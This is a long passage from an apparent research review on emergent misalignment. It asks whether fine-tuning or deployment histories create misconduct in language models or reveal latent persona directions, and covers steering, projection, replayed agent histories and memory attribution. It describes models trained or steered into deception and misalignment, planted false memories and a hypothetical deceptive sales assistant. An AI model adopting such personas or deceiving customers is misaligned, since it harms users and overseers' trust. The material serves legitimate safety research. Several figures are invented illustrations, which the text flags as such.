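Suppose the electronics shop teaches its assistant a new returns policy for headphones. The assistant will probably also apply the policy to earbuds, sometimes to speakers and rarely to fridges. A researcher could forecast this fairly well from how close each product is to headphones in the starting model's activations, because the similarities the model already represents between products guide how it generalises. A successful forecast wouldn't show that the assistant already held the policy, since the policy came from the shop.

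The same could be true of evil answers after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues predicted where a lesson would spread, given that the model had learned it. We would expect that spread to be orderly whether deployment changes a model's values or reveals dispositions it already had. Neither study measured how inclined the starting models were to do harm and showed that the more inclined ones changed more.

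Misconduct can be predictable across models as well, still without anyone measuring a latent trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and tested them in others. They found that the rate in a new field, r_new, followed from the rate in the training field, r_trained:

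Φ⁻¹(r_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(r_trained).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31 per cent of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84 per cent, its rate of unsafe home-repair advice would rise to 54 per cent.

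For each pair of fields, one line fitted most of the models and training settings well. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, it explained 97 per cent of the variation in the converted rates. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out of the fit and predicted its results, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe answers. But using the line still requires training the model first to measure r_trained. A common line could also reflect either the same latent persona in every model or the same way of generalising.

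Departures from the line may be more informative about individual models. Learning to give reckless sports advice changed OLMo-3's medical advice much less than it changed that of the other four models. OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A latent trait that differs between models should help predict such exceptions. A measurement that only predicts how quickly a model learns the sports advice would not be evidence of such a trait.

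### Ranking the models in advance

A stronger test would ask which models will change, while holding the history fixed. It could run as follows:

1. Name the trait, such as willingness to mislead people when it pays, and choose how to measure it in a starting model.
2. Measure it in every model, then publicly register their ranking and the predicted size of each change.
3. Give all the models the same sales history and the same placebo, with several copies of each.
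4. Measure deception in new situations and compare the results with the registered forecasts.
5. Repeat the test with an unrelated history, keeping the same ranking.

The forecasts need competition. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task of predicting unintended behaviour from a dataset and an untrained model together, but a test of latency also has to show how much the model adds. A forecast from the history alone gives every model the same number. In the earlier three-job example, deception rose by 28 points in P, 4 in Q and 16 in R after the sales job. These invented forecasts show how the comparison might turn out:

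| Basis of forecast | P | Q | R | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History alone | 16 | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| How fast each model learns a harmless habit | 22 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Measured latent trait | 26 | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |

Predictions from the history alone match the average shift but none of the differences between the models. Most of the improvement comes from knowing how readily each model learns anything, so the measured trait accounts only for the reduction in error from 24 to 2.7. If the trait predicted the shift no better than the harmless habit did, the experiment would have found only differences in how readily the models learn.

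Simple facts about a model, such as its size or age, may also predict the shift. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and its severity correlated with model size at 0.67. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, size didn't explain which models were most susceptible, but the two newest of the eight changed least. A ranking by latent deceptiveness would therefore have to predict the shift better than a ranking that put older models first.

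Choosing the measurement is the hardest part. Projections onto a trait direction can't be compared directly between models, because the models' activations have different scales and their directions may capture different versions of the trait. Experimenters could divide each projection by how much that model's projections normally vary across harmless answers. They could also measure how strongly a prompt has to push the model before it deceives anyone, which comes closer to measuring a latent disposition.

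Researchers must use different questions to measure the trait and the change. Chen and colleagues point out that a higher starting rate automatically makes the measured gain smaller. A model that happens to give a few extra deceptive answers on the first test will also seem to change less by the second, so a real link between latent deceptiveness and later change could disappear or even reverse in the results.

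The test also needs many models. Three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. With eight models, the rank correlation between forecast and result would have to be about 0.64 to have less than a 5 per cent chance of arising by luck, and with 12 it would have to be about 0.50. These figures assume that the models are independent, so several sizes of Qwen would provide less evidence than the same number of models from different developers.

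A correct ranking would still have more than one explanation. P might have had weaker safety training than Q, which could make a deceptive character easier to detect in P and also make any new bad habit easier to teach. Repeating the test with histories that teach different kinds of misconduct would help distinguish these explanations. If the measured trait is specifically a willingness to mislead people for gain, it should predict lying in sales and in tutoring better than it predicts rudeness after a history that rewards insults. Weak safety training should predict all three about equally well.

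## Removing or adding a direction that existed before exposure

A measurement along a direction in the starting model can predict a shift even if the direction doesn't help cause it. To test whether the direction causes the shift, researchers have to intervene on it. If it does, blocking it during the exposure should prevent the shift, and adding it to the unexposed model should reproduce the shift. So far, researchers have run these experiments only with narrow fine-tuning as the exposure, not with a deployment history.

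### The two operations and their controls

As a language model processes a token, each layer reads a long list of numbers, h, and adds its own results to it. To block one direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, h · u is how far h extends along it, and h′ is what the next layer receives. If a trait takes up several directions, which together form a subspace, the formula becomes

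h′ = h − QQᵀh.

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Qᵀh gives the component of h along each direction, and multiplying by Q combines these components into QQᵀh, the part of h that lies in the subspace. The experimenter subtracts this part from h, which is called projecting the subspace out.

Adding a direction, or steering, uses

h′ = h + α s u,

where s is the typical length of h at that layer and α is the dose. A dose of 0.3 pushes the activations along u by 30 per cent of their usual length.

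Suppose h is (5, 5) and u is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · u is 7, and projecting out u subtracts (4.2, 5.6). That leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. If s is 10, steering at a dose of 0.2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to h and gives (6.2, 6.6).

Projection and steering might each change a model's behaviour simply by disturbing the model, so each needs a random control. The control for projection removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at the same layers, and the control for steering adds a random vector of the same length. If the random version has the same effect, the effect is not specific to the direction being tested.

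### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested both removal and addition on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a subspace he extracted before his fine-tuning. He ran the same answer through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. He used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sport and programming.

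The subspaces from the four fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. Writing style explains little of what they share, since the shared subspace overlapped by only 0.18 with a subspace Nadaf built from contrasts such as formal and casual writing.

He then tested whether the very first step of fine-tuning already pushes a model towards misalignment. On its first step, the training algorithm he used moves nearly every weight by the same amount, up or down, whichever lowers the training loss. Nadaf calculated

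R = ∇M · d, where d = −sign(∇L).

L is the loss on the training data, M is the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A positive R means the first training step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

R was higher for insecure code than for the same code with a stated teaching purpose on 69 per cent of 75 questions, though the average difference was only about 7 per cent of the push common to both. R also predicted how far each question's margin would move during training, with a correlation of nearly 0.8 even after 375 steps. But R for one dataset predicted the effects of the other almost as well, so much of that success reflects how easily some questions move under any training. The formula for R doesn't include the persona subspace, so the forecast can't show that the shift runs through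 it. When a judge scored the finished models' free answers, the models trained on the teaching version were, if anything, slightly more misaligned.

The interventions provide much stronger evidence. For the main ones, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and tested it on other subjects.

| Intervention on the persona subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projected out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no projection, 27.5% with a random subspace |
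| Projected out only while an already misaligned model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with no projection, 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Projected out of the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no projection |
| Its main direction added to the untouched model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |

Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the models in the first row, so their good behaviour came from their trained weights. The result also held for reckless sports advice and after a second pass through the financial data. The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's usual Assistant character, but excluding that overlap did not change the result.

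Steering the untouched model more strongly increased misalignment, from zero at a strength of 0.10 to 5.6 per cent at 0.20 and 45.4 per cent at 0.30. At least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent throughout that range.

The weight gradient determines how training changes each weight. Projecting the subspace out of it stopped fine-tuning from changing what the weights write directly into the subspace, but did not affect misalignment. The model's original weights may already be able to write into the subspace, so that fine-tuning only has to change their inputs, which would fit the latent view. Alternatively, some of the misconduct may not depend on the subspace at all, which would also explain why projecting the subspace out of a finished model removed only about a third of the misalignment.

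Nadaf studied one 14-billion-weight model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA. He extracted the subspace after instruction tuning, so he can't tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training. Its origin matters for the persona selection model, which traces such characters to pretraining, but matters less for deployment, because the subspace was in the starting model either way.

More seriously, the projection also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice about 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained under the projection never did. That model may never have learned to give reckless financial advice, so there was nothing to spread to other subjects. Nadaf also can't rule out that the projection removed the model's ability to portray any bad character.

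His random control was also fairly weak. A random four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space contains, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of the activations' squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Removing an unrelated subspace that contains an equal share would be a fairer comparison.

### Blocking the shift but keeping the lesson

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reduced broad misalignment in a model that still learned to write insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA while projecting out a single misalignment direction. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, but only to 4.4 per cent when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate as the random control (8.0 versus 10.4 per cent of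 its code).

This makes it less likely that blocking works only by preventing learning. However, Drake and Eberstadt took their direction from a model that fine-tuning had already misaligned. They could also detect it in the pretrained model's activations, but Nadaf's method gives stronger evidence that the direction existed before exposure.

The outcome depends on the training method as well as the starting model and the data. With the same insecure code, LoRA made 3.4 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning all the weights made 0.3 per cent misaligned. If a latent disposition was responsible, whether it appeared depended on how the exposure changed the weights. An agent that stores its experience as notes might therefore give a different result from one that stores the same experience in its weights.

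How researchers block a direction matters too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice while steering the model away from the misalignment direction throughout. Misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-weight model, while steering along random directions produced no such rise. They suggest that training compensated for the constant push by moving the model further towards misalignment. Projection removes whatever lies along the direction, so training has no constant push to compensate for.

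### Single features that control misconduct

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. Its 2.1 million features came from the pretrained model underlying GPT-4o. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, tried steering with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

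The strongest was what Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, described earlier, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made even the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that steering away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal advice. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent.

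Different features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. No single feature produced the same mix of misconduct as any of the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen several characters or traits together.

After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, further training on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. We would expect such a quick recovery if the original fine-tuning had only strengthened an existing character that further training could weaken again. But a model might also quickly unlearn a habit it had only just acquired, so this is weak evidence for the latent view.

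Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering experiments in four open models, using versions they had fine-tuned only on harmless advice. They picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misconduct, and steering with about a fifth of these caused misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

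In three of the models, they used a stricter control than a random direction: they steered with features chosen at random from the 200 that harmful fine-tuning had shifted most. At their best settings, these features made an average of at most 0.2 per cent of answers misaligned, while the selected features averaged between 2 and 5 per cent.

Steering away from the features that caused the most misalignment didn't always remove it effectively. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the strongest feature failed to realign the harmfully fine-tuned models across all subjects. A direction can therefore be sufficient to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't act through it.

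Vetter and colleagues also tried to produce the shift with human-written web pages that had strongly activated three of the features. They turned the pages into conversations, keeping the content and tone, and fine-tuned the models on them. At most 4.6 per cent of answers became misaligned, and in that case almost a third of all answers were incoherent. The conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from such pages, described earlier, produced more misalignment (up to 10.8 per cent of answers) and much less incoherence. Conversations based on random pages had a weaker effect, so the subject of the pages mattered, but it wasn't enough by itself.

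One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that conversations written by a model do this more efficiently. If so, fine-tuning would create the assistant's tendency to act like a villain, but not the villain persona itself.

### Having a representation and having a disposition

If researchers could stop the novelist mentioned earlier from thinking about cruelty, she could no longer write her villains, and it would be hard to teach her to behave like one. If they instead filled her mind with cruel thoughts all day, she might start to talk like her villains. Neither experiment would show that she had been a cruel person.

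Blocking a direction in a model can show that the shift produced by the exposure depends on that direction. This counts against a strong version of the created view, in which the exposure builds broad misconduct from nothing, but it doesn't show that the starting model was already inclined to misbehave.

Steering is even less like an ordinary trigger, because the experimenter supplies the internal state that a trigger would have to produce. It resembles the device in the philosophers' example that makes a dead wire live just as a conductor touches it. Some steered answers also look like role-play, since Gemma 3 sometimes added that its cruel plans were only hypothetical.

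A direction can also exist in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. When Drake and Eberstadt added their direction to the released version of Qwen2.5-32B, none of its 800 answers to the standard questions was misaligned. At the same strength, a direction they had extracted from the released model itself made 11.5 per cent of answers misaligned. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, although the models showed no misalignment in tests.

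To show that the starting model had a latent disposition, researchers would need evidence that ordinary situations activate the direction in that model and that misconduct follows. They could give fresh copies of the sales assistant's starting model a sales target they are about to miss, a rude customer or the promise of a bonus, without mentioning villains or asking them to play a role. They would measure how far each situation moves the activations along the direction, compared with a similar situation without the pressure. They would also measure how often the copies deceive anyone.

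Steering experiments can measure how far a model's activations must move along a direction before its behaviour changes. In Nadaf's model, misalignment was almost absent at a dose of 0.15 and reached 5.6 per cent at 0.20. If pressure to sell moved a model's activations by a similar amount, the model began to deceive, and projecting out the direction stopped the deception, that would be strong evidence of a latent disposition. If the pressure moved the activations by only 0.01, the model could represent a deceptive salesperson but would probably need further training to act like one.

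The evidence on triggers is incomplete. The toxic persona feature is active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. But those prompts name the role, so reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, offers a better test. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect advice or insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a character such as a "bad boy".

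A score carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour, so by Khalidi's standard training on scores looks more like triggering than teaching. But the many scores in a training run carry more information than one, and these scores directly rewarded bad answers. A reward for sales, given regardless of honesty, would be a trigger less closely related to the bad behaviour.

### What would favour creation

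If the shift formed even with every known prior direction blocked, that would support the view that deployment created it. In the closest existing experiment, *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data. It selected 20 features that could both cause and reduce misalignment, and penalised the model whenever fine-tuning moved one of them in the harmful direction relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Averaged over six subject areas, this reduced misalignment by 93 per cent and weakened the narrow behaviour that the data taught by only about 4 per cent. But with longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty.

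This doesn't show that training created a new disposition. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again, they found other features at the same layer that could control the misconduct, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. Both searches used a fixed dictionary of features that didn't come from the harmful fine-tuning, so the replacements were probably available in the starting model too. Also, the penalty only discouraged the model from using the 20 features, whereas projection would have removed them.

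A stronger experiment would take the direction that carries the misconduct after blocking and add it to the starting model. If it caused the same misconduct there, the starting model could already have used it. If it worked only in the exposed model, that would suggest that exposure created the disposition, but one failure in the starting model wouldn't be enough to show this. The direction that had no effect on the released Qwen2.5-32B did cause misalignment in the pretrained model that Qwen2.5-32B was built from, so the direction can't have been new.

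Researchers also need methods that can detect new directions. Vetter and colleagues point out that their method can only show which existing features fine-tuning strengthens or weakens. If researchers describe every change in terms of old features, they will find old features even if exposure created something new. Vetter and colleagues suggest using crosscoders, dictionaries built from both models' activations together, which could reveal features that exist only after exposure.

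## Replaying histories with parts removed or replaced

Forks and experiments on internal directions begin before the exposure, but investigators often arrive after the agent has changed. Suppose the owner of the electronics shop discovers in July that the sales assistant has been calling ordinary speakers waterproof. The shop kept a full log and saved a checkpoint at the end of each month. An investigator can run two copies of the assistant from the same checkpoint, one with its history intact and one with a single part of that history altered. The difference in the copies' behaviour estimates what the altered part contributed.

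Reading the log would take much less work than replaying the history, but it can't distinguish a cause of the change from something that merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into this problem when they analysed a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the malicious text had reached the agent in a response from an outside service. But 84.6 per cent of the test tasks delivered the text that way, so the figure mostly reflected the design of the test. Language models are also poor at finding causes in logs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that on one benchmark the best model identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time.

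The investigator first has to choose a checkpoint. Shah's method is to rerun the agent from successive points, without editing anything, to see where chance can still change the outcome. Suppose the investigator runs 20 copies of the sales assistant from each checkpoint. About half become deceptive when started from the end of January, February or March, but nearly all do from the end of April onwards. Something in April probably committed the assistant to its later behaviour. The investigator should look for the latest point from which reruns still often end well. Earlier points will look important too, because a rerun from January also repeats April, which may go differently this time.

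Shah has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known causes. Replaying a real shop's history would also require simulating the customers, because the original customers were responding to what the assistant wrote the first time.

### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the history that an agent can see, such as its conversations and notes, from the state of its environment and software. They describe four kinds of edit to the visible history:

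| Edit | Change to the record | Example for the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct versions replace errors | Each false product claim becomes an accurate one |
| Change of source | The same words appear to come from someone else | The false claims appear under the name of the shop's previous assistant |
| Placebo history | Harmless or idealised content of the same length replaces the original | Conversations about delivery times replace the sales pitches |
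| Injected content | A chosen item appears where there was none | A note that a false claim won a sale goes into the March checkpoint |

If healing the record stops the deception, the false claims were necessary for it, and if injecting false claims into the March checkpoint starts the deception, they were sufficient. The placebo serves the same purpose as in a fork.

Changing the apparent source of a claim can greatly change how a model responds. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers showed models identically worded wrong claims about maths and logic problems, either as the model's own reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from one of the other sources than when they appeared as the model's own reasoning.

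This edit could help test the persona selection model. Suppose the sales assistant keeps lying after reading its own past lies, but not after reading the same lies attributed to a predecessor. Plain imitation of nearby text wouldn't explain the difference very well. A better explanation would be that the assistant treats its past conduct as evidence of what sort of character it is. Kaplan's results are a reason not to assume this, since Qwen hardly changed after reading 100 harmful exchanges written as its own.

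Replays of this kind are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on why agents fail, working from summaries. One coder found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

### Editing the record but not the world

An agent's past actions affect its surroundings as well as its notes. By July, the sales assistant's false claims might have attracted customers who enjoy a confident pitch, and its high sales might have led the manager to raise its target. Healing the notes changes neither the customers nor the target, so the comparison measures only the record's direct effect, meaning its effect on an agent in the world as it now stands.

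Suppose the unedited assistant deceives 30 per cent of customers. It deceives 18 per cent with healed notes, and 2 per cent if the original target and mix of customers are also restored. The direct effect of the notes is 12 percentage points, but the total effect of the false claims is 28. An investigator who edited only the notes would miss more than half of the total effect. To measure all of it, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the event or changing the history and the world together.

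Earlier changes to an agent's environment can greatly affect its performance. In one coding test, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9 per cent when they started each bug from a correctly repaired program, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on earlier work, including its mistakes.

A healed record can also contradict what is happening around the agent. The assistant's notes might describe six months of accurate advice while customers keep returning water-damaged speakers. An agent would never normally be in this situation, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

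For studying dispositions, however, the direct effect is often the right one to measure. If the investigator freezes each copy and gives it the same new test questions, the assistant's real customers and target no longer matter, and any difference between the copies comes from what each carries with it. The total effect is more relevant to the owner, who wants to know why the shop ended up with a deceptive assistant.

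### Checking that a replay is faithful

A replay is useful only if the restored agent behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a language model, so the agent itself could not vary. The script worked in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, 5 or 20 per cent of the time. The researchers saved the environment at 24 points, restored each snapshot and compared its continuation with the live run.

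The snapshots were byte-identical, and the restored processes used the same random seed as the live run. Yet the continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower tool failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. They differed because each restored process started the stream of random numbers that decided when tools failed from the beginning, while the live run had already used part of it before the snapshot. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the stream, all 24 continuations matched the live run at both rates.

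Two simpler checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in every state because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grades also always matched because the script retried each tool until it worked. The reliable check is to compare an unedited replay with the live run, step by step.

In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring the database files could have no effect, without any error message, because the software kept using an old copy in memory. The same fault could ruin a study of the sales assistant. If the investigator deleted its notes from the disk but the program still had them in memory, the assistant would keep lying and the notes would appear not to be the cause. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that irreversible actions and changing outside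 services can make the original state hard to restore from text alone.

Exact replay may be impossible for hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Even if a model always chooses its most likely next token, its replies can vary because rounding errors can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests to one hosted model with the same random seed. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. This is a small sample, but Shah also treats exact replay as something to measure rather than assume.

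Investigators can still run many replays of a hosted model, with and without edits, and compare the rates of deception. This could show, for example, that repairing the notes lowers the rate from 30 to 18 per cent, but not that the assistant would have told a particular customer the truth, because that conversation might have gone differently even with the notes unedited.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, correct for this randomness by running each version of a history at least twice:

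excess = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions.

Suppose an edited and an unedited replay give different answers 35 per cent of the time, while two unedited replays differ 18 per cent of the time and two edited ones differ 22 per cent. Replays of the same version differ 20 per cent of the time on average, so the edit accounts for about 15 points of disagreement. The unedited replays serve as the noise floor, as copies with the same history do in a fork.

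### Content, length and imitation

A long history gives an agent both more experience and more text in its context, and either could change its behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, separated the two by rewriting the record of a repeated Trust Game. In each round, two copies of the same model chose to cooperate or defect. They earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected, but a player could earn more by defecting against a cooperator. Each player had instructions to maximise its own long-run score.

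Showing the players more of the past usually reduced cooperation. Liu and colleagues then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

| Model | Last 2 rounds only | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
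| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, since the last three columns all use 80 rounds. Another control, in a different game, supports this. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time when 78 invented rounds were all cooperative, but only 3.1 per cent when they mixed full cooperation with full defection.

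However, every model cooperated more after 78 invented rounds than when it saw only its last two real ones. If the edit had only removed the influence of past defections, we would expect cooperation to return to roughly the level in the first column. The friendly invented rounds seem to have raised it further, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the real record did.

It is also unclear whether the model's values changed. A model that sees 80 rounds of defection has good reason to expect more, and defecting may then be the best way to follow its instructions. The record could have changed the model's beliefs about its partner but not its aims. Editing the defections out of the record would then restore cooperation even though the model's values had not changed.

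Liu and colleagues also found that when they switched off Llama-3.3-70B's step-by-step reasoning, it cooperated in every round of the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history. They conclude that reasoning makes the decline worse. But players that never defect produce a history without defections, so the two versions of the model were not given the same history. Giving both versions the same fixed history would be a better test.

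A long history can also give an agent more of its own behaviour to imitate. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with a stock-trading simulation like the one Menon and colleagues used. The agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a while and then switch back. For most of the four models they tested, the longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agent was at returning to its original goal.

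To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was equally long. Drift fell substantially on every measure except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell its old stocks. They then restored the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that imitated these strings would fail to trade, which counted as drift. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected.

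These results point to imitation rather than length as the cause of the drift, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence from the nonsense replies only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Having one model continue another's record also gave limited support to the idea that reasoning about the goal helps. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less likely to copy nonsense. The experiment does show why drift in an agent's actions is weak evidence of new values, because an agent that repeats random strings has stopped pursuing its goal without adopting another.

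For the sales assistant, an investigator could separate imitation from learning by leaving the old replies in its notes unchanged but swapping the ratings, so that the five-star ratings followed the honest replies. If the assistant kept exaggerating, it would probably be copying its earlier replies. If it became honest, the ratings must have mattered. Xu and colleagues made this kind of edit to records of experiments that GPT-6 Astra used to choose a data collection method. Swapping the scores between methods changed its choices, but moving each method and its score together to another place in the record did not, which suggests that in that task, at least, the model responded to which methods had worked.

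### Tracing a change to single memories

If editing all the notes changes the agent's behaviour, the next step is to find out which notes mattered. The simplest method is to remove one note at a time, restore the same state and see whether the agent acts differently. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 45 simulated household tasks. Removing one memory made no measurable difference to behaviour in 86.9 per cent of 1,041 comparisons. There was also almost no correlation between how closely a memory matched the current situation and how much it helped. An investigator who searched the sales assistant's notes for the word "waterproof" might therefore miss the notes that mattered.

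A memory that makes no difference when removed can still have contributed, because another memory may have the same effect. Suppose the sales assistant has three notes. Note A records that calling a speaker waterproof won a sale. Note B is a summary of the same sale that the assistant wrote a week later. Note C is a reminder that it is behind on its monthly target. The investigator tests every combination and gets these invented rates of deception:

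| Notes present | Rate of deception |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| C | 10% |
| A, B, or both | 32% |
| C with A, B, or both | 40% |

With all three notes, the assistant deceives 40 per cent of the time. Removing either A or B alone leaves the rate at 40 per cent because the other is still there. Removing both lowers it to 10 per cent, and removing only C lowers it to 32 per cent. Testing one note at a time would therefore show an effect only for C, the reminder, and miss the larger combined effect of A and B, the notes about the false claim.

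The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result between its contributors, handles this case better. The investigator imagines adding the notes in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the rate when it arrives:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [D(notes before i, plus i) − D(notes before i)].

Here D is the rate of deception with a given set of notes. Note A raises the rate by 30 points if it comes before B and does not change it if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 15 points. B's value is also 15. C adds 8 points in any order. The three values add up to 38 points, the whole rise from 2 to 40 per cent.

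Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, show that this happens whenever two harmful memories can fully substitute for each other. They also planted false memories in an agent that answered questions about long conversations. In one case, two differently worded memories both gave the wrong month for a trip to Italy. Across 285 cases with redundant pairs, removing one memory at a time identified only 12.3 per cent of the planted memories, while a method based on Shapley values identified 83.2 per cent. Deleting the memories selected by the Shapley method corrected the answer in 68.4 per cent of cases, compared with 6.3 per cent for those selected by removing one at a time. In another case, removing one at a time singled out a harmless memory, much as it did the reminder in the example above. The planted errors were factual, which made them easier to score than changes in values.

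Shapley values have a weakness of their own. Suppose instead that neither A nor B has any effect alone, but together they raise deception from 2 to 32 per cent. Each would again get a Shapley value of 15, although the remedy is different, because removing either one would now be enough. Removing one note at a time would attribute the full 30 points to each and so count the effect twice. To tell the two situations apart, the investigator can calculate the interaction:

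D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B) + D(neither).

With redundant notes this is 32 − 32 − 32 + 2, or −30. With notes that work only together it is 32 − 2 − 2 + 2, or +30.

Testing every combination of notes soon becomes impractical, since 30 notes have more than a billion. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 random orders of the five memories that the agent had retrieved. ContextCite, a method Liu and Li describe, removes random subsets and fits a simple formula to the results. Grouping notes about the same event and removing them together would also make sense. The investigator should keep the rest of the retrieved notes fixed. Otherwise, the memory software may replace a removed note with a similar one.

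Existing logs can't replace these experiments. According to a theorem in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), if an agent retrieves the same number of memories on every run, we can't determine from its logs how much any memory contributed. Suppose an assistant always retrieves three notes and deceives 30 per cent of customers. The notes might cause all of the deception, with each adding 10 percentage points, or the assistant might deceive 30 per cent of customers without any notes. The logs fit both explanations because they contain no runs with fewer notes.

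Guo and colleagues emphasise that a memory's effect also depends on the other memories, the situation and the model that reads it. A note that makes the assistant lie about speakers in July might have done nothing in January. So the claim that this note caused the deception applies to one agent at one time.

### What it means if deleting the memories works

Suppose the investigator replaces all the assistant's notes with placebo notes of the same length, and its rate of deception falls from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, the same as the starting model's. The change was then in the assistant's stored state, not in its weights. If the assistant remained deceptive, the cause could be a weight update, but it could also be an overlooked copy of the notes or an overlooked change in its instructions.

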